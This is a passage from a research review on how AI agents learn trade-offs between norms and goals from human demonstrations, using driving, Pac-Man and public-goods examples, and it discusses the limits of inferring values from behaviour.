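Wu and Lin tested ethics shaping in three simulations. In the first, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk. The room contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts a crying baby but hurts a quiet one, and the robot's original reward ignores both effects. There are 48,620 shortest routes, so the robot can choose one that treats the babies better without taking longer. Ethics shaping made the robot hurt fewer babies and comfort more. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people did, because it planned its route. The people wandered at random and helped only when they were next to a crying baby.

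In the other two simulations, the agent drove a car in fast traffic. In one, it had to avoid injured cats in the road. With ethics shaping, it hit far fewer of them, with no significant change in collisions or reward. In the other, it had to rescue elderly people stranded in traffic by driving to them. With ethics shaping, it rescued many more but earned slightly less reward from driving. Wu and Lin wrote the rules that the simulated people followed in all three simulations, so the results show that an agent can learn a clear pattern, but not that real records contain one.

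The estimate of human behaviour also exaggerates majorities. Wu and Lin assume that each state has only one right action and treat each recorded choice as evidence for it. At the confidence level they chose, each additional record of an action multiplies its odds by 19. If 6 of 10 drivers go straight at a junction and 4 turn, the estimated probability of turning is about 0.3%, and the program could penalize turning as if almost nobody did it. It would treat a norm as almost absolute even if a large minority broke it for good reasons.

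The constants that scale the bonus and the penalty determine how much a norm counts against the goal. Wu and Lin tuned these constants for the best performance, so the method doesn't learn this trade-off either.

### Switching policies in Pac-Man

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the orchestrated design on the video game Pac-Man. The player gains 10 points for each dot eaten and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 for being caught by a ghost and 1 for each step. Two capsules in the maze each scare the ghosts for 40 frames, during which Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The norm, which the agent had to learn from examples, was not to eat ghosts.

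The examples came from a program that had trained with a penalty of 1,000 for every ghost eaten. To imitate human error, Noothigattu and colleagues replaced 3% of its moves with random ones. IRL on 100 of these games produced a reward with a large penalty for eating ghosts, and reinforcement learning turned that reward into a norm-following policy. This policy ate only 0.03 ghosts per game and scored 1,268.52 on average, out of about 1,370 possible without eating ghosts. A policy trained on the ordinary score averaged 1,675.86 out of a possible 2,170.

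The orchestrator is a contextual bandit, a learner that looks at the situation, picks one option and sees the result of that option only. Its options were the two policies, and the only feature of the situation it saw was the distance to the nearest scared ghost. For each policy, it keeps an estimate of the payoff and of how uncertain that estimate is. At every step, it draws a plausible payoff for each policy, follows the one with the higher draw, and updates its estimate from the result. The payoff is

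payoff = λ × (norm reward now + norm reward expected later) + (1 − λ) × (score now + score expected later)

where the user sets λ anywhere from 0 (score only) to 1 (norm only).

These forecasts have the same flaw as the policies in the bridge example. The expected norm reward is calculated as if the agent will use the norm-following policy for the rest of the game, and the expected score as if it will use the score-seeking policy, but it cannot do both.

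The agent's behaviour changed abruptly with λ. It ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below, and almost none when λ was above 0.22. This is mostly due to the rewards. A ghost is worth 200 points in the game and about −930 under the learned reward, so the two cancel when λ is about 0.18. A designer who merged the rewards with the same λ would expect a similar jump.

For moderate values of λ, the orchestrator learned to use the norm-following policy while any ghost was scared and the score-seeking policy the rest of the time. A person can easily check this rule, although Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the policies may not be readable.

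The routine works because Pac-Man can break the norm only during short, visible periods, and the bandit's input included exactly the feature that marks them. The same kind of rule would leave the car driving back and forth on the way to the bus bridge. The orchestrator also had little room to improve the score, because the norm-following policy alone already came within about 100 points of the highest score possible without eating ghosts.

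A bandit for the speeding driver would need congestion as an input, as well as whether there is an emergency. Otherwise it might choose the goal-seeking policy even on the congested road. It would also need to take as input how much time speeding saves, which a merged reward includes automatically.

### Three ways to combine two policies

Glazier and colleagues compared three orchestrators for use with the penalties that MESC-IRL learns. Their goal-seeking policy does not account for the norms. Their norm-following policy maximizes the goal reward minus the learned penalties, so it already reflects the trade-off inferred from the demonstrations. Putting any weight on the goal-seeking policy therefore moves the agent away from that trade-off and makes the norm matter less in its choices. This weight is set by the experimenter rather than learned from the demonstrations.

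The greedy orchestrator takes the action with the highest value under either policy. Glazier and colleagues define penalties as non-negative, so no action can be worth more with the norms than without them. The higher value therefore always comes from the goal-seeking policy, and the greedy agent ignores the norms.

In weighted averaging, the agent multiplies each policy's probability for an action by that policy's weight, adds the results, and picks an action at random according to the combined probabilities.

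The third orchestrator uses multi-alternative decision field theory (MDFT), a psychological model of how people choose between several options. A person's attention moves back and forth between the attributes of the options, such as the taste and the healthiness of dishes in a cafeteria, while preferences build up. In the orchestrator, the options are actions and the two attributes are the probabilities that the two policies give them. Each moment of deliberation has three steps:

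1. Attention falls on the goal or the norm, with probabilities equal to their weights.
2. Each action gains or loses preference according to how it compares with the average of the others on that attribute.
3. The result is added to the preference built up so far, which fades a little each time. Similar actions also hold each other back slightly.

Deliberation ends after a fixed number of moments or when one action's preference reaches a threshold.

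### The compromise example

Glazier and colleagues argue that MDFT can express choices that weighted averaging cannot. Their example has three actions, which we can imagine as three speeds:

| Action | Probability under the goal-seeking policy | Probability under the norm-following policy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the limit | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Drive slightly over | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Drive far over | 1/2 | 1/6 |

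The middle action has a weighted average of 1/3 whatever the weights. The other two share the remaining 2/3, so at least one of them has 1/3 or more. The middle action can therefore tie for most likely when the weights are equal, but it can never be more likely than both of the others.

People often prefer the middle option in such cases, which psychologists call the compromise effect. It resembles the preference for moderation that a weighted sum of rewards could not represent. Glazier and colleagues cite earlier work to show that MDFT reproduces the effect with weights of 0.55 on the goal and 0.45 on the norm.

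However, the printed equations do not produce this result. When attention is on the goal, driving far over the limit gains 1/4 and keeping to the limit loses 1/4, and the reverse happens when attention is on the norm. The middle action is average on both attributes, so it gains nothing in either case. The slight inhibition from its two neighbours also cancels out, because one neighbour's preference is always as far above zero as the other's is below. The middle action's preference therefore stays at zero while one of the extremes is ahead.

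The original psychological model also adds random noise to each comparison, but the printed equations leave this noise out. With noise, the middle action can be chosen most often. It competes with both extremes because it is similar to both, so the two extremes tend to rise and fall in score together and split their wins.

The general claim still holds without the noise. The model as printed would never pick the middle action, which is the opposite of a compromise. Weighted averaging cannot reproduce that behavior either, because it always picks the middle action a third of the time.

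Glazier and colleagues also prove that MDFT can reproduce any set of choice probabilities if it has as many attributes as there are actions. The proof gives each action its own attribute, makes the chance of attending to that attribute equal to the desired probability of choosing the action, and stops deliberation after one moment. Because a model this flexible can fit any behaviour, its fit does not explain why people behave as they do. Whether the two-attribute version can match every weighted average is an open theoretical question, but it came close in a test on 100 random cases.

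### The test on 100 grids

For the main comparison, Glazier and colleagues generated 100 random grids like those they had used to test MESC-IRL, which learned each grid's constraints from 200 demonstrations. They then shifted the weight from the norm to the goal in steps of 0.1 and recorded 200 paths per grid for each orchestrator and weight.

MDFT took shorter paths than weighted averaging at every weight, and it broke fewer constraints and incurred lower penalties. Its paths were also closer to the demonstrations, especially when most of the weight was on the norm. Glazier and colleagues suggest that averaging dilutes the importance of the constraints, whereas MDFT focuses on them for most of its deliberation.

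A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that weighted averaging samples actions from the averaged probabilities, so it sometimes picks poor ones. Suppose there are two actions, and both policies give the better one a probability of 0.6. Weighted averaging takes the worse one 40% of the time, even though the goal and the norm agree. MDFT always takes the better one, because it is ahead at every moment of deliberation. MDFT has this advantage even when all the weight is on one policy and there is nothing to orchestrate. A fairer comparison would be with a method that averages the probabilities and then takes the most likely action.

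The test also cannot show that orchestration beats merging. It scores agents on steps and violations, and a planner that maximizes the merged reward already makes the best available trade-off between the two, to the extent that the learned penalties are correct. When all the weight is on the norm, MDFT follows that planner. An orchestrator would therefore need some other advantage to justify it, such as being easier to inspect or acting more like a person.

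### Human-like compared with whom?

Glazier and colleagues describe the trade-offs as human-like because MDFT has reproduced effects found in psychology, such as compromise. But an optimal planner produced their demonstrations, so close agreement with it suggests, if anything, that an agent does not share people's inconsistencies.

*Making Human-Like Moral Decisions* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2022), by some of the same researchers, compared MDFT with decisions collected from people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The MDFT orchestrator mimicked these decisions better than weighted averaging, and it also made better decisions. This is the most direct support for the claim so far. But as explained above, weighted averaging is a weak baseline, because it can choose the worse of two options 40% of the time even when that option has no advantage,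 which people rarely do. A stronger test would compare MDFT to the maximum-entropy model with a merged reward, which also allows for human error.

### Deciding how long to think

Deliberating over every move takes time. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) proposed SOFAI (for "slow and fast AI"), an architecture that deliberates only when it seems worthwhile. It borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive thinking and slow, effortful reasoning. A fast solver proposes an action based on past experience, and a "metacognitive" component either accepts it or calls a slow solver. The component can make this choice at every step or once for a whole sequence of steps. The second option would avoid the turning back in the bridge example.

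Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues tested the idea on the 9-by-9 grids in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022), with MDFT as the slow solver. The component evaluates whether to call MDFT if the system has little experience of the current cell, the path is going worse than usual, or the fast solver has low confidence in its proposal. It then checks whether there is enough time and whether the expected gain is large enough.

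Each agent produced 1,000 paths on each of 10 grids. At first, SOFAI relied mostly on the slow solver. After about 450 paths, it had stored enough experience to use the fast one more often. Overall, SOFAI earned more reward in less time than either solver alone. The fast solver did badly by itself because it couldn't learn from the slow solver's good paths.

Ganapini and colleagues also report that SOFAI's paths were more human-like than the fast solver's. They used the output of MDFT, one of SOFAI's own parts, to represent human behavior, so the result shows that a system containing MDFT behaves more like MDFT than a system without it.

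SOFAI also moves away from learning trade-offs from people. Its slow solver learns values through reinforcement learning with the grid's actual penalties, not from demonstrations, and a hand-written rule divides attention between the goal and the norm. The best-performing version in 2022 attended only to the norm once a path had broken it many times. A 2025 journal version, *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* by Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, makes attention to the goal depend on how the length of the path so far compares with the usual length. An agent that is running late therefore gives less weight to the norm, as some drivers do, but nobody estimated the size of this change from drivers' behavior.

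The 2025 study reports that SOFAI matches or beats the slow solver in most respects, but its supplementary experiments are less favourable. The table gives results with a fast solver that moves at random a quarter of the time. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Experiment | Reward, slow solver alone | Reward, SOFAI | Time per path, slow solver alone | Time per path, SOFAI |
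|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main, 4 penalized moves | −208 | −122 | 236 ms | 70 ms |
| Supplementary, 4 penalized moves | −158 | −196 | 101 ms | 34 ms |
| Supplementary, 3 penalized moves | −40 | −94 | 63 ms | 37 ms |

SOFAI was faster in every experiment, but it earned more reward only in the main one. Each experiment used only 10 random grids, so a few difficult ones could change the ranking. The evidence that SOFAI is faster is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes better decisions.

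The metacognitive component has a setting for how serious mistakes would be. Raising it from its lowest to its highest value cut average violations per path from 1.75 to 0.94 and increased the share of moves sent to the slow solver from 22% to 34%. A designer could use such a setting to make a car use the slow solver more often near a school. Neither study of SOFAI's navigation compared its choices with those of human participants.

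A 2023 workshop paper, *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*, applies a similar idea to moral choice. It starts from the observation that people rely on both moral rules and cost-benefit reasoning, which helps make their decisions robust. A driver who combined the two would usually keep to the speed limit without calculating anything, and would weigh the limit against the goal only when something unusual happened.

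## What do real people's choices reveal, and what do they leave hidden?

Most of the demonstrations so far came from simulated agents, and the researchers who built those agents knew their true weights, but nobody knows a real driver's. A study of people can check whether its inferred rewards predict what people do, but rewards that predict behavior well can still misrepresent the reasons for it.

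### How much do drivers weigh each other's interests?

Letting another car merge is an unwritten norm that costs a driver a little time, so highway merges are a natural place to look for a trade-off between norm and goal. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, studied 92 merges from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101. They used IRL to learn what drivers want for themselves, which can include a short delay, a comfortable ride and some distance from other cars. They then estimated how much each driver counts the other driver's reward as well. Psychologists call this a person's social value orientation and write it as an angle, φ:

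utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other driver's reward

| Angle | Name | What the driver maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| −45° | Competitive | Own reward minus the other's |
| 0° | Egoistic | Own reward only |
| 45° | Prosocial | The sum of both rewards |
| 90° | Altruistic | The other's reward only |

Angles in between are possible too. Suppose letting a car in delays the driver by 2 seconds and saves the other driver 6. The driver gives way if 6 sin(φ) is more than 2 cos(φ), which is true when φ is above about 18°. Someone who gives way could therefore have any angle from about 18° to 90°, just as one speeding trip in an emergency could only put an upper bound on w.

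The program narrows down the angle by predicting the path a driver would take at each candidate angle and favouring the angles whose predicted paths are closest to the recorded one. Each driver's best move depends on what the other does, so the program looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of paths in which no driver could do better by changing only their own path.

Schwarting and colleagues measured the average squared error in predicted positions and compared it with a baseline in which each driver treats the other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes:

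| Model of the drivers | Error relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| They respond to each other, and all are egoistic | 0.947 |
| Each has the fixed angle that fits the merge best | 0.821 |
| Each has an angle that the program updates during the merge | 0.753 |

The last row is the 25% improvement the study is known for. About a fifth of it comes from modeling drivers as responding to each other, before adding any concern for others to the model.

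The updated angle predicts best, but it is hard to believe it measures how much a driver cares about other people. In the merge the paper describes in detail, the driver already in the lane at first leaves no gap, and the program estimates an egoistic angle. A few seconds later the driver drops back, and the estimate becomes more prosocial. Once the other car is in, the driver closes the gap and the estimate becomes egoistic again. People's concern for strangers probably doesn't change that quickly. The driver may have noticed the merging car late, or dropped back to avoid a crash. The study also finds that merging drivers are more competitive than the drivers they merge in front of, but this may not show how much they care about others either. A merging driver's lane is about to end, and the same person might give way on the next trip.

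This matters a great deal if a driverless car is supposed to learn how considerate to be, but little if it only has to predict whether a gap will open.

The estimate also depends on when the program observes the driver. In a simulated merge with a true angle of 80°, the estimate was vague while the cars were far apart, quickly became accurate when they had to negotiate, and drifted away from the true value afterwards. *SocialTraj* (2025), a later system for predicting traffic, at least tracks this uncertainty. It uses a Bayesian form of IRL to maintain a probability distribution over each surrounding car's angle, which it updates as the car moves.

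### Mixed driving styles

Drivers also differ in what they want for themselves. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) inferred separate reward functions for individual drivers from recordings of everyday traffic. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) trained reward models on people's own trips and found that the learned styles matched the real ones closely, with small deviations in some situations.

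Fitting one reward to everybody is riskier. *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026), a master's thesis that uses simulated drivers, describes two ways this goes wrong. If two conflicting styles are equally common, the learned reward can settle on one arbitrarily or swing between them. If a few reckless drivers are mixed in with many safe ones, the reward reflects some of their recklessness, and a car trained with it crashes more often than a safe driver would. Koev's remedy is to let the designer choose how considerate the car should be and steer the learning towards that choice, while the car still learns how to drive from the data.

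*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) instead tries to separate the constraints all drivers share, such as speed limits, from the goals that differ between them. It sorts trips into groups, learns a reward for each group, and looks for constraints that apply to everyone. So far the evidence for this method comes from a simulated grid.

*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) gives one of the clearer answers to how well weights learned from some people carry over to others. Pairs of people drove small personal vehicles next to each other. At each moment, the program listed possible paths for the next three seconds and treated the one closest to what the driver did as the driver's choice. In each round of fitting, it used maximum-entropy IRL to learn weights from nine of the ten pairs, then ranked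 the dropped pair's options with those weights. On average, the path the driver chose ranked above about 90% of the alternatives.

The paper's likelihoods imply that the fitted model typically gave the driver's choice a probability of about 3.5%, compared with 2.3% when all the weights were equal and 0.8% for random guessing. On the logarithmic scale that the study uses, about 70% of the improvement over chance therefore came from choosing sensible features, and only the rest came from learning their weights. The fitted weights were also not good enough to drive with. They were based on single moments, so they missed problems that build up over a whole trip, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place, and the planner uses different values for several of them. Anyone estimating how a driver trades minutes against a norm over a whole trip would probably face the same difficulty.

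### Private gain against the common good

The driving in traffic recordings reflects skill, attention and luck as well as the driver's priorities. Economists study the conflict between private gain and group benefit in a simpler setting, the public-goods game. In each round, every player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a shared project. Each unit contributed pays a fraction of a unit to every player. If the fraction is 0.4 and there are four players, someone who contributes 10 gets 4 back and loses 6, but the four players together receive 16. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player would earn more by keeping their own money while the others contribute.

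Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied IRL to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people who played this game for 7 to 30 rounds. They first grouped players with similar histories. Their measure of similarity can stretch or compress time, so a player who stops contributing in round 3 counts as similar to one who stops in round 7. In the 10-round games, this produced six groups.

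For each group, Hausladen and colleagues then fitted a model in which players have hidden intentions, each with its own reward function. Players may switch intentions between rounds. The researchers estimated the rewards and switching probabilities that make the recorded contributions most likely, given what the other players contributed. Adding a second intention improved the fit the most, so they settled on two, which they interpret as cooperating and defecting.

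The method found types of player that economists already knew, such as people who never contribute and people who nearly always do. It also found players who contribute generously until some round and then stop for good. One group was new, which the paper calls "Switchers". They keep changing between cooperation and defection, and make up 21.4% of all participants. Their share falls as the games get longer, from 41% of players when there are 7 rounds to 34% with 10 rounds, 10% with 20 and none with 30. Earlier studies had put between 18.5% and 32% of their players into leftover categories such as "confused" or "other".

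Hausladen and colleagues argue that switching is a distinct way of making decisions rather than noise, but their own figures leave room for doubt. Switchers changed intention 39% to 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. Their likely intention in one round was almost unrelated to their likely intention in the round before, and they responded only weakly to what other players did. A model with one intention and a rationality parameter near zero might describe such people about as well. The drop in longer games also fits the idea that many players need several rounds to understand the game. Researchers have long disputed whether people contribute in these games out of concern for others or out of confusion. Hausladen and colleagues say that the dispute remains unresolved and concede that similar contributions can have different motives.

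The paper's practical advice may hold despite this doubt. If Switchers often reverse their defection, being patient with them makes sense whether the cause is a change of heart or a misunderstanding of the rules. But a machine that learned from Switchers' choices would need to know which cause applied.

### One record, several explanations

The same problem affects the norm weight inferred for the speeding driver. Speeding on 10% of ordinary trips gave a w of 0.82 with the rationality parameter β fixed at 1, which implies speeding in almost every emergency. Suppose the record also includes emergencies, and the driver speeds in only 90% of them. With β still at 1, fitting the emergencies requires 30 − 10w to equal ln(9), or about 2.2, which gives a w of 2.78, so no single w fits both kinds of trip.

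If β can vary, there are two equations and two unknowns:

β(6 − 10w) = −2.2

β(30 − 10w) = 2.2

The right-hand sides are equal and opposite, so the penalty for speeding, 10w, must be halfway between the gains of 6 and 30. That gives 10w = 18 and w = 1.8, more than double the estimate from ordinary trips alone. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 24β = 4.4, so β is about 0.18. According to this fit, the driver cares more about the limit than we thought but acts on it less reliably. The predicted chance of speeding to the late interview, where speeding gains 12, falls from 98% to 25%.

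The new estimate fits the record perfectly, but so do others:

| Explanation | w | β | Predicted speeding when late for an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver often picks the worse option | 1.8 | 0.18 | 25% |
| The same, but a minute in the emergency is worth 10 instead of 5 | 3.3 | 0.08 | 15% |
| One emergency in nine was a false alarm, and the driver knew it | 0.82 | 1 | 98% |
| Ten people share the car and always pick the better option: one has a w below 0.6, eight are between 0.6 and 3, and one is above 3 | varies | very high | 10% to 90% |

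Recording more trips of the same two kinds would never distinguish between these explanations, because each one predicts exactly the observed rates. Kasenberg and Scheutz encountered a milder form of this problem on their small grid, where a range of weights led to the same path.

Some ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying v and w by ten and dividing β by ten changes no predictions. Adding a bonus for every kilometre closer to the hospital wouldn't matter either, because every route from the same starting point would collect the same total. The ambiguity between the rows of the table does matter, because they lead to different predictions about what the driver will do next. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate work out which differences between rewards cannot be detected under each of the common models of choice. They also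 derive the conditions under which a wrong model of choice still leads to sound conclusions about the reward.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

What people do depends both on what they want and on how well they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing behaviour alone is not enough to separate the two.

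Changing some signs in the speeding example gives a driver with opposite preferences who behaves the same way. Suppose someone dislikes saving time and enjoys breaking the limit, but tends to pick whichever option they like less. Their v is −1 on ordinary trips and −5 in emergencies, their w is −1.8, and their β is −0.18. Since β(6v − 10w) is exactly what it was before, this perverse driver also speeds on 10% of ordinary trips and 90% of emergencies. The two drivers would behave identically on any other road too. Yet a machine that tried to give the perverse driver what they supposedly want would speed on every ordinary trip and keep to the limit in every emergency.

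The perverse driver is almost as simple an explanation as the ordinary one, because the two differ by only a few minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a reasonable preference for simple explanations does not pick out the true combination of wants and errors over others that would serve the person badly. An observer has to add what they call normative assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, and no amount of observation can supply these. The study of personal mobility vehicles made such an assumption by requiring every weight to be zero or more, which rules out reversed preferences from the start.

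Nobody seriously suspects drivers of wanting the opposite of what they choose, but milder versions of this problem are harder to rule out. If w is 1.8, speeding on an ordinary trip carries a penalty of 18 and a gain of 6, so every such trip counts as a lapse in the model. But perhaps the driver was late on those days and a minute was worth more than 3, in which case speeding was a considered choice. A machine meant to help the driver should correct lapses and respect considered choices, but the recorded speeds are the same in both cases.

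### When mistakes help and when they mislead

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) examined how much it matters when an observer makes a wrong assumption about people's errors. They used simulated people whose rewards and biases they knew. Some were too optimistic, some overestimated their control over random events, and some looked only a few steps ahead.

When the program treated these people as merely noisy (the maximum-entropy assumption), its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted agent on a grid headed for a small reward nearby because it could not see a bigger one further off. The program inferred that the bigger reward could not be worth much more than the small one.

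A mistaken belief can distort the estimate of a norm weight in the same way. Suppose our driver thinks that speeding saves 10 minutes when it saves 6, and speeds on 10% of ordinary trips. With β at 1, the driver's w is 1.22. An observer who assumes that the driver knows the true saving will get 0.82 and conclude that the driver cares less about the limit than they do. Researchers have tried to build known biases into models of driving. *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2019) uses cumulative prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains, losses and probabilities. It warns that a driverless car whose model assumes rational drivers may mispredict them and cause a collision.

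Chan and colleagues also found that if the program knew a person's bias, it could often learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. In a simulated merge with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, so the program learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake when the reward put enough weight on speed and merged normally otherwise, so the program could learn something about how much the driver valued speed.

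Knowing a person's bias roughly may be enough. In many of the simulations, a program that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. But real people have several biases at once, and some may be unknown. Chan and colleagues worked with simulated people partly because there is no independent record of a real person's reward to check the answer against.

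### What could narrow the answer down?

An observer can tell many of the explanations in the table apart by watching drivers in better-chosen situations, if we assume there are no perverse drivers. Suppose that on another ordinary route, speeding for ten minutes would let the driver catch an earlier ferry and save 12 minutes in all. The driver with a w of 1.8 would speed on 25% of these trips, and the one with a w of 0.82 on 98%, so the observer could tell them apart after a few weeks of commuting, without seeing any emergencies. More generally, two kinds of ordinary trip with different savings are enough to determine both w and β, as long as an ordinary minute is worth the same on each. The driver's choices in emergencies would then help show how urgent those emergencies were. To detect the ten people sharing a car, the observer would have to follow each of them separately.

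Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits this reply but does not refute it. Although new situations cannot prove that the observer's assumptions about mistakes are right, they can show that a particular set of assumptions is wrong, as the emergencies did for β = 1.

A researcher can also ask people questions, as MORAL does, instead of waiting for the right trip. The largest public set of answers about driving norms comes from *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021). The researchers showed 65 experienced drivers pairs of simulated videos in which a car handles the same situation in two ways, and asked which was more reasonable. The drivers gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs, which the researchers chose to bring out conflicts among 14 rules. More than 90% of respondents agreed on 45% of the pairs, and the split was 60 to 40 or closer on 11%.

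These answers reveal a good deal about how people rank one rule against another, but almost nothing about how they weigh a rule against a goal of their own, because the viewers were not trying to get anywhere. Helou and colleagues also note that speed is difficult to judge from a simulation, which makes the answers less useful for studying speed limits. When *ScenicRules* reused the data, it had to leave out its rule about making progress towards the destination because of the dataset's limitations. Its example of a goal that outranks traffic rules, an ambulance driving against the flow of traffic, came from the designers, not the viewers.

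A third reply is that the observer often knows the goal already, as Glazier and colleagues' method assumes. A navigation system has the driver's destination, but not the urgency of the trip. In the table, doubling the value of an emergency minute raises the norm weight w from 1.8 to 3.3, so an error in the assumed urgency causes a nearly proportional error in w. Urgency also distinguishes an emergency from any other trip to the hospital, and the driver may have only a vague idea of it.

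### Why do people obey?

Even an exact w would not show why the driver keeps to the limit. Some drivers respect the rule or care about the people it protects. Others are afraid of a fine, and others drive at the speed they have always driven. A model that looks only at ordinary trips under normal enforcement gives all of them the same w. They come apart when conditions change:

| Motive | If the speed cameras go | If the limit on a familiar road drops |
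|---|---|---|
| Respect for the limit | Still speeds on 10% of ordinary trips | Slows down |
| Fear of a fine | Speeds on 75% of them | Slows down where there are cameras |
| Habit | Still speeds on 10% of them | Keeps to the old speed, at least for a while |

The 75% figure assumes that β is 0.18 and that fear accounts for the whole w of 1.8, so removing the cameras leaves a gain of 6 with nothing to offset it. Arnold and colleagues' thieving shopper would look honest in a well-guarded shop.

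One could include the fine in the model of the environment, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do, and treat only the remaining aversion to speeding as the weight of the norm. But that remainder depends on how likely the driver thinks a fine is. Suppose a fine is as bad as 150 minutes of ordinary delay. If the driver thinks there is a 10% chance of a fine on a speeding trip, fear of it accounts for 15 of the 18 points against speeding, and respect for the norm accounts for the other 3. If the driver thinks the chance is 12%, fear accounts for all 18, leaving none for respect. Few observers could measure such a belief to within two percentage points.

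A method that searches for constraints shared by many drivers can also mistake the effect of enforcement for a norm. Everyone in a town may slow down at the same place only because there is a speed camera. The best evidence would come from places where only enforcement changes, such as a road where the police have switched off the cameras and the drivers know it.

Other people's behaviour can also affect a person's choices. Hausladen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of public-goods experiments in which 61.3% of participants were conditional cooperators, whose contributions depend on what others give. If drivers are similar, the weight w reflects both the driver and how others drive, so a value learned where nearly everyone keeps to the limit will be too high for a road where nearly everyone speeds.

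If a machine mistakes drivers' fear of getting caught for respect for the rules, it will predict that they drive more carefully on an empty road at night than they do. If it models the fear correctly and then copies the drivers, it will speed wherever nobody is checking.

### The missing emergencies

Emergencies are rare, so suppose the record contains 1,000 ordinary trips and only 10 emergencies. A program that keeps β at 1 will estimate w at 0.82, the same value it would get from the ordinary trips alone, because there are too few emergencies to change the estimate.

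A program that lets β vary does use the emergencies, but its estimate of w is very sensitive to each one. The estimate is 1.8 if the driver sped in 9 of the 10 emergencies and 2.07 if the driver sped in 8. If the driver sped in all 10, the best fit pushes β up without limit and w down towards 0.6. A driver who speeds in 90% of emergencies in the long run has a 35% chance of speeding in all of any particular 10, which would make the estimate of w a third of what a representative record would give.

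Most people have at most one or two emergencies in years of driving, so the observer has to pool the emergencies of many drivers instead of following each person separately. This raises the same problem as the ten people sharing a car, because the observer cannot easily tell from a pooled record whether there is one inconsistent type of driver or several consistent ones.

Many recordings don't show which trips were emergencies. GPS data include a car's speed but not whether someone is bleeding in the back seat. If the 10 emergencies are recorded as ordinary trips, the estimate of w changes only from 0.82 to 0.81. That change is small enough to be mistaken for noise, so the most important exception to the speed limit would be missed.

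Driving researchers report the same gap. Helou and colleagues point out that demonstrations are more realistic than answers to questions but harder to obtain for rare or dangerous situations. In the research workshop notes *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving*, Cornelisse writes that the field is getting good at modelling normal driving, but that rare, high-stakes situations remain difficult. There has been progress in small, controlled settings. Researchers could stage an emergency in a simulator and record as many trips as they wanted, but the participants would know that nobody's life was at risk.

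The real emergencies recorded may also come from an unrepresentative group of drivers. Someone who would never break the speed limit has good reason to call an ambulance instead of driving, and anyone who does so is missing from the data. The people who do appear are more likely to have been willing to speed, which would make the norm look weaker than it is for drivers in general.

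## Does the fact that people make a trade-off show that it is acceptable?

Suppose an observer knows for certain that the driver's norm weight w is 0.82. A company could then build a car that speeds whenever this driver would. If a pedestrian asked why the car may do so, the company could answer that drivers do the same. That would explain where the weight came from, but it wouldn't justify using it, just as the fact that many drivers tailgate doesn't justify building cars that tailgate.

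Philosophers call the missing step the gap between "is" and "ought", and usually trace it to David Hume. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) quotes the philosopher Daniel Singer's statement of it: "There are no valid arguments from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion." A normative statement tells people what to do or what is right. "Most people think speeding is wrong" is not normative, because it only reports people's moral opinion. A learned weight is not normative either, because it only describes what someone did.

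The argument for copying drivers therefore needs another premise, such as "a machine may make whatever trade-offs people make". This makes the argument valid, but the premise must also be true. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, give two reasons to reject it. Most people cheat a little, and machines that copied this would do harm. People also don't want to have all the values they observe in others, so they can hardly want machines to have them all. In the 2021 paper, Kim and colleagues add that someone would have to say which facts justify the premise, which brings back the original problem.

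Some researchers build the premise into a definition. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, for example, describe ethical decisions as those that align with a certain value system. By that definition, the two drivers who share the car both decide ethically when the hurried one speeds to an interview and the careful one refuses to. The definition suits engineering because a program can check whether an action fits a given set of weights, but it doesn't settle which value systems a machine may act on.

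### Acceptance and acceptability

Planners of power stations and waste sites have faced a similar question for decades. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, argues that governing a risky technology well requires considering both social acceptance and ethical acceptability. Social acceptance means that a community accepts or merely tolerates a technology. Ethical acceptability depends on the moral issues the technology raises, which a community can overlook.

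One of Taebi's examples is a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana. The company asked local communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility". Some did, but the company had not told them that the plant carried radiological risks, and it had consulted communities further away instead of those next to the proposed sites. In another example, a poor country agrees to store a rich country's nuclear waste because it needs the money. In both cases people accepted the proposal, but they lacked information, were the wrong people to ask, or had little power to refuse.

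The same faults can affect a driving norm. Residents of a street may put up with speeding because they don't know how much it raises the risk of a fatal crash, or because they have given up complaining. If an observer records only what drivers do, the residents don't appear in the data.

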